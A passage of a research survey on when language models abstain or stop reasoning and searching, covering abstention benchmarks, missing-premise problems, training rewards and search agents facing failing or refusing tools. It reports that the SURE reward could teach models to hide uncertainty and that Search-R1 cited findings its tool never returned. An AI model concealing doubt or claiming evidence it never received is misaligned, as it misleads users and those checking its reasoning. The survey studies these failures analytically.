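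| Reason to abstain | Example | What would remove the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown answer | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | Waiting |
| Missing context | How much of a drug should a dog get at 5 mg per kg, if the owner doesn't give its weight? | A question to the owner |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | Recalling who wrote it |
| Subjective question | Who is the most innovative inventor today? | Nothing, unless people agree on a standard |
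| Ambiguous intent | When did "we" last miss the NCAA tournament? | A question to the user |
| Stale facts | What is the audience score of a television show's latest season? | A search |

The datasets also include answerable questions, so a model can't do well by always abstaining. The main score is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly to include any reply that expresses enough uncertainty, so a forecast with clear caveats could count even though it gives an answer.

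| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B (Qwen2.5 32B with reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (Llama 3.3 70B with reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |

Model size had little effect on abstention, as the two Llama 3.1 models show, but reasoning training reduced it substantially. Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop of 24%. The table shows that this means percentage points, since recall fell by 28 points for s1.1 and 20 for the distilled Llama model.

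Comparing each model with its own starting point is a good design, but the fall in abstention may be exaggerated because the researchers cut off chains of thought at 4,000 tokens and then inserted a "Final Answer" prompt, which may discourage abstention. They ran o1 through OpenAI's service without this step, and it abstained about as often as the ordinary models. Reinforcement learning also did little harm in the one series of models they tested after each stage of training. Recall fell from 67% to 66% in the 70-billion-parameter version and from 53% to 51% in the 8-billion-parameter one.

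Longer reasoning also had mixed effects. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens improved its accuracy, but its recall stayed flat on one set of mathematics problems and fell on another. On science questions, o1 abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

#### Doubt in the chain, certainty in the answer

The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their chains and then gave a definite answer. One test question consisted only of the last part of a longer problem, "How many bolts in total does it take?" In its chain, s1.1 wrote that it needed more context, but it then made up an earlier conversation about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

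Another problem gave the times for two journeys, partly by train and partly by car, but left out the total distance. The model s1.1 answered that the train went at 80 km/h and the car at 100 km/h. But the train must be faster, because in the problem, covering 200 km by car instead of by train adds half an hour.

A model that expresses doubt in its reasoning chain has not always recognised a problem with the question. When Kirichenko and colleagues scored the reasoning chains along with the final answers, recall rose but precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, fell. Models such as s1.1 also doubt themselves on questions that have an answer.

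A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's question) raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision. It told models to say "I don't know" when the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification when a question was unclear or made a wrong assumption. Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that this fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, but the improvement suggests that some failures occur because models treat every question as an exam problem with an answer.

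#### How far to trust the judge

Llama 3.1 8B decided which replies were abstentions. It agreed with human labels 88% of the time, missed 17% of real abstentions and, going by its other scores, wrongly flagged about 9% of definite answers. If a model's true recall is r, its expected measured recall is

0.83r + 0.09(1 − r)

A true gap of 32 points between two models would then appear as about 24, so such errors make differences look smaller. They could create a false difference only if the judge made different errors on reasoning models' replies. This can't be ruled out from the human-labelled sample, because its replies came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which aren't reasoning models. The judge's prompt also included whether each question called for abstention, which could have biased its decisions.

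### Missing premises

In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (April 2025), Fan, Li and colleagues studied mathematics problems that lacked a necessary fact. They define a premise as missing if the problem has exactly one valid answer with it but not without it. They made 582 such problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, by deleting one number from each question and checking that it had become unsolvable.

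| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 156 | 103 | 54.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |

In tests by Fan and colleagues, three reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a question was missing a number, while two ordinary models wrote slightly less. When asked for the value of *a* with no other information, DeepSeek R1 produced thousands of tokens and answered 2. According to the paper, reasoning models often identified the missing information early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant.

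Longer reasoning did not always go with worse abstention, since o1 had the highest abstention rate in the table. How much information is missing also matters. At its default effort, o1 abstained on 95% of the GSM8K questions in AbstentionBench, compared with 55.7% here. Kirichenko and colleagues removed everything before the final question, which makes the omission obvious, whereas a problem with one number deleted still looks complete. The two studies also used different judges, so some of the difference may come from scoring.

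### Recognition without abstention

Psychologists distinguish monitoring (assessing one's own thinking) from control (using that assessment to decide what to do next). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to language models and warns that researchers use "metacognition" loosely, for anything from a confidence score to a written reflection. A model that detects that a question lacks a number needed to answer it, but answers anyway, would have succeeded at monitoring and failed at control.

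Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, looked for this pattern in five open reasoning models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 1,000 mathematics problems made unanswerable, for example by deleting or blurring key information. The prompt explicitly allowed "I don't know". The models failed either by inventing the missing detail and giving an answer, or by reasoning in circles until they reached the limit of 10,000 tokens.

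The researchers then interrupted the failed chains at many points and told the model to answer immediately. The model abstained at least once in more than half of the circular cases, but less often in the cases with an invented answer. When asked why the question was unanswerable, the models often gave the right reason. But that prompt reveals that something is wrong with the question, and repeated interruptions give the model many chances to say "I don't know". The same interruptions might also produce abstentions on hard questions that do have answers.

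Liu and colleagues trained linear probes to separate answerable from unanswerable problems, which provided evidence that did not depend on leading questions. The probes' accuracy rose as the reasoning continued and was mostly above 80% by the end. The network therefore contained information about answerability, but a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use in choosing its answer. The rise may also partly reflect what the model had already written about the missing detail.

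"Err knowingly" is too strong a description of these results. The models had less confidence in "I don't know" during failed chains than during successful ones, so they may have had only weak evidence that the question was unanswerable. In that case it was reasonable to keep checking, since a number that seems to be missing from a problem can sometimes be worked out from the others.

Liu and colleagues' method stops the reasoning when a probe indicates that a question is unanswerable, then adds an instruction to abstain. On the test problems, this raised the abstention rate from 16.9% to 60.9% for the weakest model and from 54.2% to 78.2% for Qwen3-14B. Qwen3-14B's accuracy on answerable problems fell only from 66.6% to 65.0%.

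#### How much of the failure is a failure to act?

*Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) measured separately whether models recognised that a question was missing information and whether they abstained from answering it. In the first test, leading open and commercial models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of such questions. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two open models on them. Another model read each chain of reasoning and recorded whether it had identified the missing information.

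| Model after training | Recognised the gap | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 77.8% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 64.7% | 52.7% |

Assuming the models abstained only after recognising the gap, Qwen3 recognised it but still answered on 14.2% of the questions, and failed to recognise it on 22.2%. The corresponding figures for the DeepSeek model were 12.0% and 35.3%. Both trained models therefore failed to recognise the gap more often than they failed to act on it, although Gu and colleagues emphasise the failure to act.

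### Confidence that does not guide effort

In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (May 2026), Cao, Qin and colleagues found a related weakness in newer models. Nine models rated their chance of success on each problem before solving it, without doing any calculation, and again after answering. The models were correct more often when their ratings were higher, but they did not consistently reason for more or less time when their confidence was low.

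Many of the models could rank their answers by likely correctness, but far fewer gave accurate probabilities. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings before answering ranked its answers well, with an AUROC of 0.818, but were poorly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.465. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to meet the researchers' standards on every measure, with an ECE of 0.132 before answering and 0.112 afterwards.

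Cao and colleagues then built a controller that used Sonnet 4.6's two ratings to decide whether to accept an answer or try again, up to four times. Each new attempt received the earlier answers and the model's stated reasons for doubt, but not the earlier reasoning. Accuracy on 1,859 questions in science, programming and visual reasoning rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts. The extra attempts helped most on questions where the model had low confidence in its first answer. Accuracy on those questions rose from 16% to 42%, while accuracy on questions where it had high confidence fell from 67% to 64%.

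The confidence ratings may not have caused the gain. In a smaller test on 100 questions, the full system got 47.0% right, while retrying at random with the same average number of attempts got 45.7%. That difference is well within sampling error. The system always returns an answer, so the study did not test whether Sonnet 4.6 would abstain when no further attempt could help.

### People and models on the same questions

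The studies so far assume that a good reasoner would stop soon after noticing a gap. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (September 2026) compared models with people in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They recruited 126 participants online and analysed data from the 83 who passed an attention check. Each participant saw six main questions from a pool of 24. The pool was half school mathematics problems and half common-sense questions from AbstentionBench.

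Participants first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", then typed an answer or explained why there was none. They recognised unanswerable questions well above chance, though in mathematics they were better at recognising answerable ones. They took about as long on both kinds. The estimated difference was 3%, and the data are compatible with a difference of up to about 20%, which rules out anything like the doubling of length that Fan and colleagues found in models.

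Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested seven reasoning models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. They warned the models in the prompt that information might be missing and told them to stop as soon as they detected that it was. All seven were worse at abstaining than at answering, and all abstained less reliably than the participants. Ordinary versions of the models were better at abstaining than at answering. The reasoning models probably produced longer chains on unanswerable questions, although the evidence for this was weak.

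The comparison favours people in some ways. Excluding a third of the participants left the more attentive ones, and the buttons made them consider whether each question could be answered. The models were given a warning but no separate step for deciding this.

#### When the models noticed the gap

A judge model labelled whether each sentence in the reasoning chains pointed out missing information. On unanswerable questions, the first such sentence appeared within about the first quarter of the chain, but the models kept reasoning. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining text may be unnecessary.

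Using the first labelled sentence makes this estimate sensitive to false alarms. The judge had a balanced accuracy of 87%, which is the average of its accuracy on sentences that mention a gap and on those that don't. Suppose it wrongly labels 5% of sentences that don't mention a gap. In a 60-sentence chain that never mentions one, it would have a 54% chance of a false alarm within the first 15 sentences (1 − 0.95¹⁵). Some chains may therefore have first mentioned the gap later than estimated, or not at all.

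### The SURE reward

Tsvilodub and colleagues used these labels to design a training reward called SURE. The training method has a model write several replies to each question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. With the researchers' settings, each reply receives

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × correct − 0.5 × (n − k) ÷ n

Here, "correct" is 1 for a right answer or an appropriate abstention and 0 otherwise, n is the number of sentences in the chain, and k is the position of the first sentence that identifies missing information. The last term is zero if the judge finds no such sentence in the part of the chain it reads.

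| Reply to an unanswerable question | k | n | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices the gap and soon abstains | 10 | 12 | 0.92 |
| Notices the gap, keeps reasoning, then abstains | 10 | 40 | 0.63 |
| Never mentions the gap and answers | None | 40 | 0.50 |
| Notices the gap and answers anyway | 10 | 40 | 0.13 |

The reward strongly favours stopping early, but the last two rows show that a model that answers anyway scores higher if it never mentions the gap, so training could teach it to hide its uncertainty. The formula also penalises chains in which the model raises a possible gap in an answerable question, checks it and correctly dismisses it. Tsvilodub and colleagues considered a different loophole, in which the model reduces the penalty by mentioning the gap later. They found that chains became shorter while the first mention stayed in about the same place or moved earlier.

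They trained three models of about 4 billion parameters and one of 8 billion. Their abstract reports that abstention improved by 14.7% on average and that reasoning chains became 44% shorter. The results section gives an average gain of 17.5 points, which may cover all three rewards they compared. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

The other two rewards help separate the effect of efficiency from that of learning when to abstain. One rewarded only correct answers and appropriate abstentions, and the other added a fixed penalty for length. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter models on AbstentionBench, leaving out subjective questions and false premises:

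| Training | Abstention recall | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 72% |
| SURE | 77% | 72% |
| Correctness only | 85% | 69% |
| Correctness with length penalty | 84% | 64% |

Rewarding correctness alone produced more abstention than SURE did, and the same was true for three of the four models on the school mathematics problems. The results suggest that abstention improved because the models received rewards for abstaining appropriately, which is a simpler explanation than the efficient reasoning credited in the paper's title. SURE's advantage was shortening the reasoning chains while preserving more accuracy on answerable questions.

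### The cost of abstaining too often

Before this kind of training, models rarely abstained when they should have answered. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention precision was close to 1 on most datasets. Methods that encourage abstention can make models abstain on more questions they should answer. When Tsvilodub and colleagues applied Liu and colleagues' probe method to Qwen3-4B, it abstained on 33.3% of answerable questions. The SURE version abstained on 18.4% of answerable questions and 83.4% of unanswerable ones.

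The practical cost depends on how common unanswerable questions are. Suppose the SURE model receives 1,000 questions and abstains at these rates:

| Unanswerable questions | Correct abstentions | Unnecessary abstentions | Share of abstentions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 417 | 92 | 82% |
| 50 | 42 | 175 | 19% |

About 60% of the questions in the SURE training data were unanswerable. If only 5% of users' questions are unanswerable, four out of five abstentions would be unnecessary. This might be acceptable in medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone and an unnecessary clarifying question takes a minute. For trivia, users would probably prefer a model that abstains less often.

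### Missing premises and irresolvable doubt

Most of these tests concern facts that someone left out, which is only one kind of doubt that further reasoning cannot resolve. AbstentionBench has 30 sets of questions, counting the separate parts of several datasets. In twelve sets the questions lack context, and in three the intent is unclear, so for about half the sets a clarifying question would usually supply the missing information. Four sets contain false premises, and six concern opinions or out-of-date facts.

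Only five sets fall under "unknown answer", and one of those consists of requests the model can't carry out, such as translating an audio file it can't hear. The others include questions about future events and unsolved problems. Models did relatively well on this group. Even Llama 3.1 8B had 79% recall, compared with 53% for false premises.

Those scores are encouraging, but the questions often contain obvious clues. A date such as 2050 shows that the answer lies in the future, and training text that mentions a famous unsolved problem usually says that it is unsolved. It is much harder to determine whether any record survives of a minor painter's birthplace. If a model can't retrieve the birthplace from its training, the question alone doesn't show whether a search would find it.

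Missing-premise problems also have a fairly clear procedure, which is to list the quantities needed and check whether the question supplies them. No similar procedure shows when further thought about an election has stopped being useful. A model could therefore learn to spot missing numbers without learning to recognise other doubts that it can't resolve. Failure on these problems is more informative than success, because a model that invents a missing number is likely to have trouble with less obvious gaps too. Some failures, though, may occur because the model expects every mathematics problem to have a solution.

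Counting abstentions also shows little about how well a model handles questions that call for a probability, because a well-reasoned 55% forecast and a vague "nobody knows" could both count as abstentions under Kirichenko and colleagues' definition. A more direct test would vary whether the model can ask the user or search, and score what it does next. Given the question about the dog's dose, it should ask for the weight if the owner can reply, and otherwise give the dose per kilogram. Given the question about the 2050 Olympics, a model with a search tool should check whether the organisers have announced a host and, if they have not, give probabilities for the likely candidates.

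## Knowing when more searching will not help

If a model searches for the host of the 2050 Olympics and finds no announcement, it has to decide whether to search again. A search agent is a language model that makes this decision repeatedly. It writes a query, reads what the search tool returns, then either writes another query or gives its answer. The program that runs the model, often called a harness, carries out each query, adds the result to the model's context and usually limits the number of steps.

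An agent can stop searching too early, for example by naming an event's host city because one blog post called it the favourite. It can also search for too long, for example by rephrasing the same query twenty times when nobody has chosen a host yet. To stop at the best time, the agent has to estimate how likely the next search is to help, and its main evidence is how its previous searches went.

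### Searching a source that has failed

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) is the most detailed study of this decision. It tested seven agents: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to search. The agents answered questions from HotpotQA, where each answer requires facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. For each question, an agent could search ten paragraphs, including the two that held the facts, and could take up to eight actions, including giving its final answer.

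The researchers made the search tool fail by replacing its results with paragraphs from other questions. They used six schedules: the tool always worked; always failed; failed for the first one, two or three results and then recovered; or worked for two results and then failed permanently.

One useless result does not show which schedule applies. Someone who knew the schedules, and thought them equally likely, could work out how much patience was worthwhile:

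| Failed results so far, with no success | Schedules still possible | Chance that the next result is genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 25% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% |

The agents did not know the schedules, and a genuine result can also be unhelpful, so they had no reason to stop at exactly four. But as useless results accumulate, an agent that uses its evidence should at some point become more likely to stop.

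#### Separating judgments, beliefs and actions

At each step, Zhang and colleagues recorded the agent's judgment, beliefs and action. For the judgment, they asked the agent in a copy of the conversation whether the last result was useful, then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the run. For the beliefs, which they recorded for three of the models, they used further copies to ask the agent how likely it thought it was to succeed if it continued and if it answered at once. The action was whatever the agent did next in the original run.

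Counting the useless results before an agent stops does not show why it stopped. If the source fails from the start, an agent that always answers at its sixth action will always have seen five useless results first. The researchers therefore compared runs at the same step, separating those in which the agent had judged every result useless from those in which it had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. Their measure, Δ, is the share of runs in which the agent answers in the first group minus that share in the second.

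Suppose each group has 100 runs that have reached the fifth action:

| How the agent decides | Answers when all results were useless | Answers when an earlier one was useful | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers at the fifth action | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Waits for the last action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers after four useless results in a row | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Often answers once it has found something useful | 0 | 60 | −0.6 |

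A negative Δ is not always a fault, since an agent that has found useful evidence may reasonably answer. The researchers fitted a second statistical model to separate the effect of useful evidence from the effect of useless results. For the three smallest language models, each further useless result lowered the chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points.

#### Accurate judgments that did not lead to stopping

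Six of the seven agents called a failing source's results useless 97–100% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5 is excluded because the researchers did not save most of its judgments. Four of the six also called a needed paragraph useful 77–98% of the time when they first saw it, so they were not simply rejecting everything. Qwen2.5-7B called one useful only 57% of the time. Search-R1 called 89% of all genuine results useless, which makes its judgments hard to interpret.

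After five such judgments in a row, most agents kept searching:

| Agent | Questions with five useless results in a row | Questions it then answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 122 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 282 | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 292 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 284 | 19 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 284 | 1 |
| Search-R1 | 165 | 29 |

Five of the seven agents therefore answered at most 7% of these questions. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 called every result irrelevant. At the sixth step it recalled that a person named Barlow was in a band, but it kept searching and ran out of actions without answering. When the harness made it answer the same question after five useless results, it was right. The researchers picked this run to illustrate the pattern, not as a typical case. When forced to answer at that point on all 284 questions, Haiku got 114 (40%) right.

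Mistaken beliefs about the value of searching only partly explain why the models did not stop and answer. Qwen3-8B overestimated its chances of success if it continued, but Llama 3.1 8B answered at only 32 of the 595 points where its own estimates favoured answering, and Qwen2.5-7B at only 267 of 2,443.

A more plausible explanation for the continued searching is that the basic prompt did not mention the limit of eight actions or that a missing answer counted as wrong. An agent that thinks it can search without limit or penalty has little reason to stop, so the researchers also tested prompts that included these facts.

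#### What each instruction changed

The table gives results for two of the models. Success is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the six schedules.

| Condition | Qwen3-8B, success | Qwen3-8B, Δ | Qwen3-32B, success | Qwen3-32B, Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 44.8% | −0.06 | 50.9% | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | 42.3% | −0.32 | 51.7% | 0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | 46.4% | −0.20 | 58.1% | 0.00 |
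| Permission and a stated stopping rule | 43.9% | −0.18 | 52.6% | 0.08 |
| Stated budget and a price per search | 45.8% | −0.19 | 57.5% | 0.09 |
| Enforced stopping rule | 47.4% | 0.33 | 57.2% | 0.33 |

Giving Qwen3-8B permission to stop made it stop early regardless of what it had found. On questions where the source would have started working again after three failures, the model answered before seeing any genuine result 55% of the time.

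Under the stated budget, the researchers told agents how many actions remained and that no answer meant no credit. The three smallest models then gave most of their answers to questions with a failing source at the last possible action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, the typical answer came at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth. The agents searched a failing source about twice as many times and did no better.

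Good's theorem implies that an ideal reasoner loses nothing by waiting until the deadline if searches carry no penalty. Zhang and colleagues accept that waiting need not reduce success. Their test with a penalty for each search is therefore stronger evidence of a fault. Models earned 1 point for a right answer and lost 0.05 points for each search, so a search was worth making only if it raised the chance of a right answer by more than five percentage points. The three smallest models still waited for the deadline. Only Qwen3-32B became somewhat more likely to stop after a run of useless results.

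Under the stated rule, agents were to answer from their own knowledge after five useless results in a row. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed it, and the other two models tested answered early regardless of their own judgments. Showing the three smallest models a running count of useless results did not make them use it to decide when to stop either.

Under the enforced rule, once the agent had judged five results in a row useless, the harness removed every action except answering. This guarantees a positive Δ, so the informative result is the change in success. Success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and the four open models without search training. When a source had permanently failed, Haiku's share of correct answers rose from 0% to 38%. Doubling the budget did not change the stopping point.

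Simply counting the words a result shared with the question worked about as well as the agent's own judgment, so the gain did not require agents skilled at judging. An agent could also score well without following the evidence closely. With a price per search, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered nearly every question and showed no sign of responding to how long its searches had been failing, yet it scored 66%, compared with 61% under the enforced rule on the same questions. Some of that difference came from fixes to its reply format that only the newer runs received.

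The rule also depends on a threshold that suits these schedules. When the source recovered only after five failures, the harness stopped one search too soon, and success fell from 41% to 20% for Qwen3-8B and from 43% to 29% for Qwen3-32B. A developer who copies the threshold of five without knowing how quickly a real search service recovers could cause a similar drop.

#### Claude Sonnet 5 and harder failures

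Claude Sonnet 5 was the only agent that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without help. It answered 69 of 100 questions whose source had permanently failed. At the same step, it was 12 percentage points more likely to answer if the source had failed from the start than from the third result. But on the 65 questions where the enforced rule took effect, Sonnet 5 without the rule used its whole budget 45% of the time. The rule raised its success with a failed source from 40% to 51%. Across all six schedules, its gain was only 2.2 points, which could be chance in a sample of 100 questions.

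Because paragraphs about unrelated topics are easy to dismiss, the researchers also tried paragraphs that were on the right topic but lacked the answer. The four open models without search training called these paragraphs useless 76–98% of the time, but after seeing five in a row, they gave an answer on no more than 23% of questions. The main results also held on 300 new questions and in a fact-checking task.

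Deep-research agents, which browse many pages to write a report, behave similarly. Zhang and colleagues cite *From Inertia to Objectivity* (August 2026), which found that such agents kept browsing results that had proved irrelevant. That paper attributes this to distorted judgment, but Zhang and colleagues' own data suggest that an agent can judge correctly and continue anyway, at least when each result is short and easy to assess. They also cite *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (August 2026), which adds a controller to the agent as a remedy. Like the enforced rule, this takes some of the decision away from the model.

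### Stopping too early

Turning on extended reasoning pushed Qwen3-32B towards answering too early. When a source had permanently failed, the model answered 11% of the questions without extended reasoning and 97% with it. But when the source recovered after two failures, the reasoning version answered 47% of the questions before seeing any genuine result.

Despite this haste, average success over the four schedules tested rose from 46% to 54%, presumably because the model could often answer from memory. Whether an agent has stopped too early therefore depends on its prior knowledge as well as on what it has found.

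Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, try to teach models when they have enough information. One of their two settings is medical diagnosis, where the model reads a conversation between a simulated doctor and patient and decides whether to end the questioning. An external model then makes the diagnosis. Their training examples come in pairs, which they build in four steps:

1. They find an exchange that raises the external model's success rate by at least 50%. The conversation up to and including that exchange gets the label "terminate".
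2. They replace only the last exchange with a different question and answer, chosen so that the success rate is below 30%. This version gets the label "continue".
3. GPT-4o writes an explanation of each label.
4. They train the model on the conversations, explanations and labels.

For example, suppose a patient has a racing heart. If the patient's last answer is that it comes on suddenly with intense fear, the diagnostic model may correctly identify panic attacks. If the doctor asked about diet instead, the diagnosis may remain uncertain. Both conversations begin identically and have the same number of exchanges, so to get both labels right, the model has to respond to the decisive fact rather than learn to stop when a conversation is long or its opening sounds conclusive.

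The other setting is mathematics, where changing a single step often made too little difference, so the researchers removed longer stretches of reasoning. They report that the method improved efficiency and success in both settings, compared with other fine-tuning methods.

The pairs teach a model only to recognise when it has enough evidence. In every example labelled "continue", continuing was the better choice, so a model trained only on these pairs might learn to carry on whenever something is missing. When a source fails, however, the agent lacks the decisive fact and further questions will not supply it.

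### Questions that no search can answer

Searching may also encourage a model to answer when it should abstain. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Kimi-K2, with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but the reported rate of correct abstention on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

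One question was about the coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis. Without search, Kimi-K2 replied that nobody had verified that the city existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania, which it called the most promising location.

Much of the average fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The figures for the other eight models give a different picture:

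| Why the question is unanswerable | Abstention without search | Abstention with search |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | 63.1% | 63.5% |
| It makes a false assumption | 67.8% | 64.1% |
| It is ambiguous or lacks context | 27.1% | 23.2% |

For these eight models, search did not reduce abstention on future events and unsolved problems, but abstention fell by about four points on each of the other two kinds of question. Search can make responses to those questions worse by returning something that nearly fits. When a user wanted to know who was playing "when the shooting started", Llama 3.2 3B's first response was a request to clarify which shooting. After a search, its answer was the band playing at an Ohio nightclub in 2004.

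#### How often pages reveal that no answer exists

Web pages and encyclopedias mostly record what people know. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check whether each retrieved document indicated that the question was impossible to answer or flawed. For unanswerable questions, only 13–22% of the documents indicated this, depending on which model ran the search.

Models abstained on 89–99% of the questions when every retrieved document contained such a sign, and on 16–20% when none did. The documents may not have caused this difference, because a famous unsolved problem is easy to recognise as unsolved and is also likely to have pages that describe it that way. When the researchers added ten artificial documents of this kind for each question, average abstention rose only from 50.2% to 53.8%. They suggest that the new documents often ranked too low for the search tool to return them, or that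 ordinary ones outnumbered them.

An agent that keeps searching for a page stating that no answer exists will often not find one. It has to infer this from the question or from the absence of results.

#### The return on extra searches

The researchers also varied the maximum number of searches for o4-mini. To measure token use, they added the tokens the model wrote, a quarter of the tokens it read, and 500 for each search, then divided the total by the number of correct responses. Appropriate abstentions counted as correct.

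| Maximum searches | Overall accuracy | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.4% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.9% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.9% | 4,661 |
| 9 | 60.8% | 7,490 |
| 19 | 60.1% | 9,120 |

Almost all of the gain came from the first three searches. Over the whole range, abstention on unanswerable questions fell from 52.3% to 46.3%.

Xie and colleagues also estimate that six models made 70.5% more searches than they needed on questions they got right. This figure relies on hindsight, because it counts every search after the model first reached the right response as excess, including one that a careful agent would make to confirm an uncertain answer. The models averaged only 0.62 searches per question, compared with 0.36 needed.

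Instructions helped more than the artificial documents. Telling the models that a question might be unanswerable raised average abstention from 50.2% to 60.2%, and adding examples raised it to 63.4%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two percentage points in both cases.

### When the search tool refuses

An ordinary search tool returns its best matches even if none contains the answer. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested what agents do if the tool instead returns a short explanation that it has no reliable results and that the index might lack the information. They used 557 questions and hid the articles that answered them from an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages.

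The table averages the results from their two sets of questions, reported in October 2026. The remaining runs ended without an answer.

| Agent | Abstained, ordinary tool | Abstained, tool refused | Right from memory, tool refused | Wrong, tool refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 94% | 1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 57% | 11% | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 3% | 33% | 40% |
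| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 4% | 45% | 47% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 1% | 5% | 94% |

The two Qwen models almost always abstained when the tool refused. Search-R1 searched more and then answered anyway. In 72% of its wrong runs, its reasoning included a finding that the tool had never returned. Its training rewarded only exact matches with the right answer, so it was never rewarded for abstaining.

The wording of the refusal also affected the result. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised Haiku's abstention rate from 57% to 81%. Placing a low-confidence warning above the usual passages had almost no effect, because the model could still use the passages.

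In the main experiment, the tool refused whenever the researchers had hidden the answer, but no real tool would have that information. Chandradevan and colleagues also tried automatic detectors with Qwen3-8B. One used the search engine's ranking scores and refused on 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other. Another used a language model to judge the passages and refused on 61% and 71%, but it also refused on 28% and 36% of the questions the index could answer. A refusal from such a detector is therefore weaker evidence that the answer is missing than the refusals in the table.

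### Whether answering from memory is a mistake

Chandradevan and colleagues want the model to abstain when the index lacks the answer, whereas Zhang and colleagues count a correct answer from memory as a success when the source has failed. Claude Haiku 4.5's 40% success rate when forced to answer looks good under Zhang and colleagues' scoring because it does not penalize the other 60% of answers.

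Whether a model should answer or abstain depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. When the models answered after a refusal, Opus 5.5 was right 49% of the time and Sonnet 5.5 was right 45% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and an error loses 1, answering every question scores slightly worse than abstaining. Answering would be clearly better if errors had no penalty, and clearly worse if the penalty were heavier. These averages may understate both models' accuracy, since the researchers graded answers by matching text and could have marked some right answers wrong.

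A well-calibrated agent would give the answers from memory that it was sure of and withhold the rest. The results for Opus 5.5 suggest that a general instruction does not achieve this. On one set of questions, a system prompt asking it to answer "unknown" when it lacked supporting evidence raised abstention from 0.4% to 21.4%. Right answers fell from 41.6% to 22.2%, while wrong ones fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. Opus followed the instruction, which was about evidence rather than confidence, but most of the answers it withheld would have been right.

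Whether an agent should answer from memory also depends on the user's purpose. Someone who asks what her employer's travel policy allows needs the document, and a plausible answer based on other companies' policies could mislead her. Someone who asks which band a musician played in would probably welcome a remembered answer. In either case the agent should say where its answer comes from, for example that its search found nothing but it recalls the band's name and is fairly sure of it. Neither study gave credit for this.

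### Three conclusions from a failed search

Suppose an agent has searched five times for the birthplace of a minor painter and found nothing. It might conclude that its source has failed, that no source it can reach contains the answer, or that no evidence survives anywhere. These claims need different support and lead to different next steps.

| Conclusion | What would support it | What to do next |
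|---|---|---|
| This source has failed | Results are irrelevant even for facts the source should contain | Try another source |
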